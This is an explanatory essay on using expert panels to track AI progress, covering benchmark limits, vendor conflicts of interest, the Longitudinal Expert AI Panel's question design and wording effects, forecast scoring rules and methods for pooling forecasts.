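# Expert elicitation for tracking AI progress: independent panels and the weight of vendor claims

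## What expert panels on AI progress are for, and the case for keeping vendors out

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for getting people who know a subject to state their judgements as numbers, usually probabilities or ranges. A panel is the chosen group of experts, who all answer the same questions once or repeatedly. Risk analysts have long used such panels where data are scarce, such as when estimating the chance of a rare failure in a nuclear plant. Data on AI progress are more plentiful, with new test results appearing almost every week, but most of what the public knows about the most capable systems comes from vendors, the companies that develop and sell AI models.

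A vendor has a stake in what people believe about its models, because those beliefs affect how investors price its shares and how closely regulators watch it. A person or organization with such a stake is an interested source. The proposal is therefore to put questions about AI progress to experts who have no stake in the answer, and to keep vendors' staff off the panel.

### Three kinds of question

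A panel may have to judge what AI can do now, what it will do by some date, or what a reported result means. People often treat these as one question, though different evidence settles each.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) assesses the real-world performance of current AI for policy makers, with the help of computer scientists and engineers.

In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast how long a software task the best model would be able to complete about half the time by the end of the year, measured in the hours a human expert would need. Cotra's median guess was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time could complete tasks of about five hours. By early March, with ten months of the year left, a newer model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra (2026),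 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative.

It is unclear whether that figure of 12 hours means such a model could take over a programmer's work for a day and a half. The research group Epoch AI tested something close to this by giving six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's work, with about as much context as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models did well at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results, and that none reliably met the group's standards. Models that score highly on well-defined tasks may therefore still be unable to do the job.

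A forecast is settled by waiting to see what happens. Testers who have access to a model can settle much of what it does now. Disagreements about what a result means may never be resolved, because two people can agree on every score and still differ over what counts as doing a job.

AI researchers know the field but most have not trained as forecasters, while superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) usually lack the technical knowledge. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American policy institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each kind of expertise.

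### Why measurement alone falls short

The usual tool for tracking AI is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score models. A benchmark becomes less useful once leading models all score near the top, which the field calls saturation. MMLU, a test across 57 academic subjects, appeared in 2020, when the best-known language model scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. Leading models then clustered in the high 80s, where, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a few percentage points could no longer separate them. Researchers respond with harder tests, but a score on the new test can't be converted into a score on the old one. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU's successor, Humanity's Last Exam, which is clearly harder, though nobody can say by how much.

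METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed its measure to avoid this problem. It gives models a large suite of tasks that people have also attempted, and rates each task by how long it takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so models from different years can be compared on one scale. Cotra used this scale. In February 2026, however, METR (2026) described even an expanded version of the suite as nearly saturated. The 12-hour estimate that overtook Cotra's expectations had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval, for one model, contains the whole central range of the forecast, from 15 to 40 hours.

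Two reanalyses show which parts of METR's chart are reliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The chart is therefore a fairly good guide to the pace of change but a poor guide to the present level.

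METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. No automatic check could have made that judgment. As tasks come to resemble real work, measuring performance again depends on expert judgment.

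Scores also depend on test conditions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance is substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that vendors often reported scores obtained with nonstandard prompting, and that third parties often got substantially lower ones. Test questions also leak into training data. GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option in MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test. Outside reviewers sometimes cannot tell whether a benchmark is sound. Mantell and Stewart report that of eight benchmark reviews Epoch AI announced in October 2026, one ended in a pass, three found flaws, and four lacked enough information for a verdict.

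Some models never reach an outside tester. Vendors run systems internally before releasing them, and may not release some of them. They also hold records of how AI changes their own work, such as productivity figures and logs of code changes. Sarma and colleagues consider these records the most informative data on how far AI is speeding up AI research. Outsiders see these models and records by invitation. For a risk assessment in the first half of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and gave it nonpublic information about their use, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

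Information from inside AI companies sometimes makes the technology look less capable than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on real work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, he put the extrapolated horizons at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of that gap must arise because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, but a reader who ignored everything vendors publish would have missed the gap.

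### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1, such as a 0.8 probability that some model will pass a certain test by June. Before anyone can mark the forecast right or wrong, the question needs a resolution, a rule fixed beforehand for deciding what happened. In this example, the rule must specify which test is used, under what conditions, and who runs it.

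The standard mark is the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

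Squaring the gap has a useful consequence. If the true chance of the event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* can expect an average score of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term comes from the event's own uncertainty, and no forecaster can remove it. The first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If the true chance is 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an expected penalty of 0.16, and exaggerating it to 0.95 raises the penalty to about 0.18. A forecaster who cares only about the score therefore does best by being honest, but a chief executive with shares to sell may well care more about the share price.

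Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a probability of 0.8, about 80% of them happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. If 30% of the events on a list happen, a person who answers 0.3 to every question is perfectly calibrated.

Both ideas need many resolved questions, and the questions people care about most have not resolved. Nobody can build a track record on forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, before AGI arrives. A good record on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to those forecasts. Sarma and colleagues quote an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which expert forecasts were "indistinguishable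 from non-expert predictions". Judgments about what a result means can never be scored, because no outcome settles them. Panels on AI progress can therefore demonstrate their value on only part of what readers want from them.

### From Delphi to repeated panels

Modern elicitation owes much to the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed from the 1950s. Experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. Anonymity keeps an expert's fame from swaying the others. Researchers still use the method, and Sarma and colleagues mention a review of 13 Delphi studies of AI's future from 2014 to 2024.

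Most early surveys on AI were simpler, one-off polls. In one published in 1973, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to build computers with adult human intelligence; 17% picked 20 years and 25% more than 50. At a 2006 conference, 41% of respondents to a similar question chose more than 50 years and another 41% chose never.

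Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, collect these older results and add a larger survey from 2012 and 2013. They asked for the year by which "high-level machine intelligence", able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2040. The mean was 2081, because a few respondents gave very distant years. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied, so the results reflect the views of those who chose to answer. The response rate was 65% among people who had attended two conferences on general AI, one organised and the other hosted by Müller and Bostrom, and 10% among members of a Greek professional association.

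Later surveys reached far more researchers, but their results depended on how the questions were worded. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 one. When the 2023 survey asked about "full automation of labor" instead, the median was 2116, 69 years later. Shifts between surveys are also hard to interpret, because experts may have changed their minds or different experts may have replied. Repeated panels question the same people each time. The main example for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025.

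Governments also appoint panels, though more for advice than for numbers. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Clare, Prunkl, Andriushchenko et al.) has an advisory panel with members from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

### The case for leaving vendors out

In 2026 Q16 PBC, a public benefit corporation (a company legally committed to a public purpose), announced a panel that it promoted mainly as independent. In its recruiting post, *Volunteer for an independent quarterly assessment of frontier AI capability*, Q16 PBC argues that how close we are to superintelligence is itself a safety question, and that the answer should not rest on the chief executives of leading AI companies, "all of whom have a clear conflict of interest". Volunteer panelists fill in a short questionnaire each quarter. Between rounds, volunteer scouts gather papers, incidents and demonstrations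 for them, and writers turn the pooled judgements into a free public assessment. Panelists may not work for any company under assessment.

The first full cycle was due to run from 1 to 31 October 2026. As of early December there is no sign of a published method or first results, so for now the plan is of interest only for its reasoning.

The stated reason and the rule do not quite fit each other. The complaint is about chief executives speaking in public; the rule shuts out every employee, including an engineer who might answer anonymously. On the other side, the post mentions no bar on people who own shares in a vendor or used to work for one. The general idea has wider support, however. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. (They let models from three vendors draft most of their report, and then checked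 the text and citations themselves.)

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A stake in the answer distorts what people report.
2. Readers cannot fully undo the distortion.
3. Enough knowledge of AI progress exists outside the companies.
4. The pooled judgements of several people beat a single judgement.

It should follow from these that a panel of experts without vendors' staff is a better guide to AI progress than what vendors say about themselves. Q16's rule depends on a stronger conclusion, that such a panel is also better than the same panel with some vendors' staff on it. That could be false even if the first conclusion is true.

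The argument depends heavily on the second premise. If readers knew the size and direction of a vendor's bias, they could correct for it and still use the vendor's knowledge, just as someone who knows their bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy can still use it to find their weight. The fourth premise depends on an unstated condition. Pooling helps to the extent that people make different mistakes, and having no stake doesn't guarantee that they will. Volunteers who share a set of scouts, and perhaps a set of friends, could all make the same mistakes.

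Whether outsiders know "enough" depends on the question. Anyone with a budget can test a released model, and some outsiders get earlier or deeper access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has evaluated leading systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But an ordinary volunteer who is asked what AI can do now, including unreleased models, has to guess or take a vendor's word for it.

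## How a panel's questions are written and its judgements collected

The people who run a panel make many of the important decisions before any expert gives a number. They choose whom to ask, turn vague claims into questions with checkable answers, supply background, and decide whether the experts can see one another's answers and revise their own. LEAP has published its methods in unusual detail. One of its questions caused enough confusion that the organizers had to rewrite their account of the answers.

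### Choosing whom to ask

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) tried to recruit the people policy makers would be most likely to consult. They drew up lists of computer scientists with highly cited work or top-rated papers, leading economists, people at AI companies, and research staff at policy institutes. Invitees could recommend others. By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

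LEAP does not follow the rule that Q16 proposes for its panel. Twenty of LEAP's industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

Only 57 of the 1,640 people on the full industry list took part (about 3.5%), compared with 96 of the 881 on the policy list (about 11%). Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered the first survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI catastrophe is common, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered.

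Murphy and colleagues correct for this with what pollsters call raking, which gives more weight to underrepresented groups until the sample resembles the original list in traits such as age, experience and employer. The headline results barely changed. But raking can only correct for measured differences. If the few lab employees who found time for LEAP think differently from colleagues who ignored the invitation, giving those few more weight does not help.

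The surveys, or waves, are roughly monthly and have five or six questions each. Nine had closed by June 2026. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 a survey. In the first three waves the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. The timer stopped whenever someone left the page, even to look something up, so the true times were probably longer. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% after the first wave and by another 4% after the second. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered the second survey.

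### From a claim to a question

The claim that AI can do research is vague, because two people could accept it while one is thinking of literature reviews and the other of new cancer drugs. "Can" is vague too, since it might mean that a system did something once, with a lot of help and at enormous cost. For one of their questions, Murphy and colleagues counted a capability as achieved only if the computing cost no more than a suitable professional's salary for the time spent. The system also generally had to be at least as reliable as people who do the work for a living.

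With those conditions added, a resolvable version might read:

> Before 1 January 2028, will an AI system on sale to the public write acceptable papers on at least five of ten unpublished research questions in machine learning? A university group with no funding from AI companies picks the ten questions. Nobody may help the system once it has the questions. The computing for each paper may cost no more than a researcher's salary for the same work. A paper is acceptable if at least two of three reviewers, who do not know whether a person or a machine wrote it, vote that it meets the standard of a named conference. If nobody has run the test by 1 January 2028, this question is void.

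This is much narrower than the original claim, since a system could pass and still be useless in a chemistry laboratory. The last sentence voids the question if nobody runs the test. If an unrun test counted as a "no" instead, forecasters would have to estimate whether anyone would pay for the test as well as what AI can do. But voiding the question may leave them with nothing to score.

LEAP's organizers asked whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. They set the default answer to "no", which stands unless the institute credibly reports a solution. If people solved the problem with AI's help, five mathematicians from the field vote on whether the AI-assisted part was original, important and unlikely to have come about otherwise. The institute does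 not consider a solution for its prize until at least two years after publication, so LEAP might still have to mark the 2027 version of the question "no" even if a correct proof is published in 2026.

The exact wording of a question can decide how it resolves. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this did not count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecaster who expected governments to step in soon was right, but the question has not yet resolved yes.

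Some claims, such as the idea that AI will speed up its own development until capabilities explode, need several questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a whole survey wave written to probe this idea, with questions about AI research and about technology companies' hiring and valuations. Careful drafting doesn't always prevent misreadings. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school lessons after finding that panelists had read it in opposite ways.

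### Baselines and ranges

Experts usually see some background before they answer, including the latest known value of whatever they are forecasting. This gives them a common starting point but may also pull their answers toward it. When LEAP asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist, panelists saw a baseline of 2%, taken from a study whose later version put the figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, which is nine times the baseline panelists saw but just over four times the revised midpoint. Murphy and colleagues report the fourfold rise and disclose in a footnote that panelists had worked from the older figure, so it is unknown what they would have forecast had they seen the revised one.

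A single best guess doesn't show how sure an expert is, so organizers ask for quantiles. The 10th percentile is the value that the expert thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below. The expert thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the 50th percentile, or median, and has a 10% chance of exceeding the 90th. LEAP typically asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles instead. On its question about work hours in 2030, the median answers were 9%, 18% and 28%.

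The middle half of the probability lies between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each person's three numbers to describe the rest, and they warn that the results may be less reliable in the tails. This is a drawback for a panel on AI, because very fast and very slow progress both lie in the tails.

LEAP scores a quantile with a rule that punishes misses on one side more than on the other. Call the stated value *q*, its level *τ* (0.25 for a 25th percentile) and the outcome *x*. The penalty is

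*τ*(*x* − *q*) if *x* is above *q*, and (1 − *τ*)(*q* − *x*) if *x* is below *q*.

Suppose an expert puts the 25th percentile for work hours at 9%. An outcome of 13% gives a penalty of 0.25 × 4 = 1, and an outcome of 5% gives 0.75 × 4 = 3. Raising the estimate by one point lowers the penalty by 0.25 if the outcome is higher and raises it by 0.75 if the outcome is lower. The expected changes cancel when the outcome is three times as likely to be above the estimate as below it, which is what a 25th percentile means. Honest quantiles therefore give the lowest expected penalty, just as honest probabilities give the lowest expected Brier score.

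LEAP rewards accurate forecasters, but Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for top performers can encourage people to state more extreme forecasts than they believe. Someone who wants to finish first among hundreds gains little from a cautious forecast close to everyone else's.

### Reasons and second thoughts

LEAP also asks panelists to explain each forecast in writing. Experts' explanations averaged 92 words, and a quarter ran past 100 words, compared with 47% of the superforecasters'. The explanations can show that two people who gave the same number had different things in mind. The organizers have also used free-text answers to write later questions. In the first wave, panelists described AI's main cognitive limitations in their own words. The organizers turned the answers into a list of limitations, including invented facts and poor long-term memory, and in the second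 wave asked what share of the panel would consider each one serious at the end of 2030.

The established methods differ in what happens after the experts give their first answers. Delphi keeps the experts apart and anonymous throughout. The summary they see between rounds sometimes includes reasons, and the final figure is usually the median or mean of the last round's answers.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. Each expert first looks into the question and answers alone. The group then sees all the answers without names and discusses them with a facilitator, partly to find out whether everyone has understood the question in the same way. The experts don't have to agree. Each makes a second private estimate, and the organizers average these.

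In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, a small group of experts meets with a facilitator to agree on one probability distribution. The experts first write down their own judgements, then reveal and debate them. The distribution they settle on should represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so they can agree on it without giving up their own views.

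| Method | Anonymity | Discussion | Final number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Throughout | None, only written feedback between rounds | Median or mean of the last round |
| IDEA | Estimates carry no names | With a facilitator, between two private estimates | Average of the second estimates |
| SHELF | None within the group | With a facilitator, after private judgements | One distribution that the group agrees on |

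*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews the experiments on Delphi. In twelve studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of judgements from people who had not interacted. They were less accurate in two studies and equally accurate in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. Many of the experiments used students answering general-knowledge questions, so it is unclear how far the results apply to specialists forecasting a new technology.

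Revision helps when the people who know least change their answers most, because the group's median then shifts toward the better informed. If everyone drifts toward the majority, the answers converge without necessarily getting closer to the truth. The kind of feedback seems to matter. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people who read others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only numbers, but their changes tended to be improvements.

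*Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of IDEA in which 76 people in eight groups estimated 14 future outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' pooled judgements were almost always better than those of individuals, and the second round improved both. Some of that improvement may have come just from taking a second look, since the study compared the same people's first and second estimates.

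LEAP has no second round of this sort. Panelists can edit a forecast for a short time after a survey opens, and they can compare their forecasts with the group's once the results are out. Discussion among several hundred busy people would be hard to arrange, though even a small trial discussion might have exposed the confusion over the question about school lessons.

The panel revises its views mainly by answering the same question again months later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the first such repeat, a question about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panelists spread their probability over the forecaster Nate Silver's scale of technological impact, where level 5 is roughly a leading brand of windshield wipers and level 10 is the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose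 between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Most people's answers barely changed, but 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point. Polling different people each time could not have shown these individual changes. Nine months of AI news also passed between the two rounds, so the shift is weak evidence about the effect of seeing other people's forecasts.

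### How wording changes the answer

The best-known example of a wording effect is the 69-year gap, mentioned earlier, between the answers to two questions in the 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the wording of both questions. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast for each reached a 50% chance.

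| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. A machine that can do every task can do all the tasks in a surgeon's job, and so can do the job. Fitting those tasks together is also a task, so this holds even if a job is more than a list of separate tasks.

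Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questionnaires. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may well have led them to give later dates.

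The forecast dates also depended on whether the question asked for a probability or a number of years. Half the respondents estimated the probability of high-level machine intelligence within fixed periods, such as 20 years. The other half estimated the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17 years. The published date of 2047 therefore combines one forecast of about 2057 with another of about 2040.

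AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a single median year. Its suggested summary combines the forecasts for tasks and occupations, and gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range reflects the surveyed researchers' answers better than the median for tasks or occupations alone, but it doesn't show how they interpreted the questions.

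Estimates of very small probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) describes a 2023 survey about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when respondents had to give a percentage, but one in 15 million when they had to give odds of one in some number and were shown examples such as the risk of being struck by lightning.

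### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

In its first wave, LEAP gave panelists three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take a person eight hours. Under moderate progress, it is an effective collaborator and can handle almost all such jobs of up to five days. Under rapid progress, no freelance software engineer can outperform it, and autonomous AI researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months. Panelists had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best fit when the organizers poll them in December 2030.

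The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The first version of the report presented these figures as the average expert's probabilities for the two scenarios. Bouchard objected that they were predicted shares of a vote. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not give the candidate a 55% chance of winning. Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, at first defended the use of probabilities in a reply below Bouchard's post, but by 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the wording. *Introducing LEAP*, its launch post, now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists "will say the world most closely mirrors" a rapid scenario.

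How much the correction matters depends on how far panelists trust the future panel. Let *p* be the chance a panelist gives to progress being rapid, *a* the share of the panel that would call it rapid if it were, and *b* the share that would call it rapid if it were not. The expected share of votes for rapid progress is

*s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

LEAP scores point estimates by squared error, which makes this expected share the best answer. If the panel were sure to be unanimous and right, *a* would be 1, *b* would be 0, and *s* would equal *p*. Otherwise, *s* and *p* can differ. For example, an answer of 23% fits a belief of about 4% if the panelist expects *a* to be 0.9 and *b* to be 0.2, but a belief of about 33% if the panelist expects *a* to be 0.6 and *b* to be 0.05.

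Bouchard illustrates the point with an imaginary vote of volcanologists in 2050 on whether an Icelandic volcano has erupted. Bouchard argues that someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should predict that 100% of them will say yes. Under squared error the best answer is 51%, so the predicted share and the probability would match in this example. LEAP's question is different because AI experts could watch the same events until 2030 and still disagree about whether progress had been rapid, while volcanologists would hardly disagree about an eruption. Many panelists probably skipped this arithmetic and wrote down how likely they thought each scenario was, in which case the original wording may have described their beliefs better than the corrected wording does.

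Bouchard's first complaint was that even the slow scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher, so panelists had no option for less progress than that. Murphy replied that the slow scenario was the best match for any slower world, and that some people thought it had already come true. On software, the slow scenario no longer looks extreme. METR's 12-hour estimate already exceeds the eight-hour jobs in that scenario, although freelance jobs are messier than test tasks. Bouchard's worry about anchoring still has some force, since panelists may take the slowest option as a hint about what is reasonable. Murphy said that LEAP was testing for framing effects.

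### When the panel's vote is the answer

The institute asked its question indirectly because nobody can look up whether progress was "rapid", and without an outcome it could not score or reward forecasts. Murphy and colleagues prefer to settle questions with outside data. Where none exist, they plan to ask the panel on the resolution date for its best estimate of the true value. They also intend to try scoring panelists by comparing their forecasts with one another's, which requires no outside outcome.

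It is reasonable to ask the panel to estimate a quantity such as the share of work hours that AI assists, because that share has a true value and better data might later show that the panel was wrong. No data could show that the panel was wrong about "rapid progress". The resolution criteria label the December 2030 poll "ground truth", but it will measure only opinion, so a panelist who predicts the result well will have shown skill at predicting what experts think. If most of the panel shares a blind spot, a panelist who knows about it can score well by predicting the mistaken vote.

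The result also depends on who votes. The question described a panel that was 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, and the institute promised to recruit a replacement panel with the same proportions if its makeup changed much. By November 2025, computer scientists were 22% of the experts and economists 20%. This shift may not matter much, since LEAP's groups of experts have so far given similar forecasts.

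For its eighth wave, in the spring of 2026, the institute wrote a clearer question of this kind. It asked panelists for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they would expect that agreement if it happened. The institute defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% probability of agreement and, if it happened, a median year of 2050.

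Even so, the summary goes further than the answers. Its heading states that most experts expect AGI before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050, but omits both the vote and the "if". Multiplying the two medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050. A footnote also describes AGI as outperforming top human performance, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) similarly argues that the full report on the fifth wave gives a very different account from the institute's blog post. Good Judgment has its own stake in this, because its business is built on superforecasters and the question was when AI would beat them.

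The institute has since asked panelists for forecasts conditional on the scenarios. In the ninth wave, they gave the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert's figures for 2100 were 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. Readers can learn from that difference without knowing which scenario will occur, but someone will have to decide which one did before the forecasts can be scored.

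## How separate judgements are combined, and what shared errors cost

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities or estimates into one. In 1907 the British scientist Francis Galton showed that the plain average of a crowd's guesses was more accurate than the individual guesses. Statisticians have since proposed many more elaborate pooling rules. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues reviewed them in *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) and found no consensus on the best one and no accepted theory for choosing among them.

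### Four ways to pool three forecasts

Suppose three experts give probabilities of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95 that some model will pass a certain test by June. The mean is their sum divided by their number:

(0.50 + 0.80 + 0.95)/3 = 0.75

The median is the middle forecast, 0.80.

A third rule uses odds, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or *p*/(1 − *p*). The experts' odds are 1, 4 and 19. With three experts, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product:

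(1 × 4 × 19)^(1/3) ≈ 4.24

Odds of 4.24 to 1 correspond to a probability of 4.24/5.24, or about 0.81.

Extremizing pushes a pooled forecast further from 0.5 by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, odds of 4.24 become 4.24^1.5 ≈ 8.72, and the probability rises from about 0.81 to about 0.90.

| Rule | Pooled probability | Brier score if the model passes | Brier score if it fails |
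|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Extremized, power 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

The mean forecast's Brier score equals the average of the experts' scores minus the variance of their forecasts. If the model passes, the three experts' scores average 0.0975, the variance is 0.035, and the mean forecast scores 0.0625. The mean therefore never does worse than the experts do on average, though it can easily do worse than the best of them. More disagreement doesn't necessarily make the mean more accurate. Douven (2026) points out in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that the formula is only an identity, and that adding people who disagree may also raise the average error. Douven cites forecasting data in which a wider spread went with larger crowd errors.

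### When each rule makes sense

The mean suits a panel whose extreme answers are not fully trusted, because differences between probabilities near 0 or near 1 barely change it. In an example from AI Impacts, two forecasts of 1% and 10% have a mean of 5.5%. Lowering the first forecast to 0.1%, a tenfold change, reduces the mean only to 5.05%, but it reduces the geometric mean of odds from 3.2% to 1.0%.

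That sensitivity is useful if the person who answered 0.1% had good reason to, but it is a serious problem if they were careless. A single answer of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other answers are, so AI Impacts couldn't use it for its survey of AI researchers. It could have capped the extreme answers first, but the result depends heavily on where the cap is set. On those data, the plain mean gave roughly the same results as the geometric mean did after forecasts below 10% were raised to 10% and those above 90% were lowered to 90%.

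The median limits the effect of a few extreme answers, which matters most when people estimate years or quantities. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation of labor was 70, while the mean was about 784,000. The choice between median and mean is less clear for probabilities. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports that the median generally did better than the mean in a sample from forecasting tournaments. Douven found the opposite in a crowd of language models.

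No single number describes a panel that has split into camps. For 2080 and 2100, the AI researchers' answers about full automation formed one cluster near 0 and another near 1. The median can jump from one cluster to the other if a few people change their answers, and the mean falls in between, where few answers are. LEAP partly avoids this by publishing the quartiles. For quantities, it also averages the panelists' probability distributions, which keeps the disagreement visible. The median superforecaster expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the averaged distribution for superforecasters gave a 25% chance that the share would exceed 70%.

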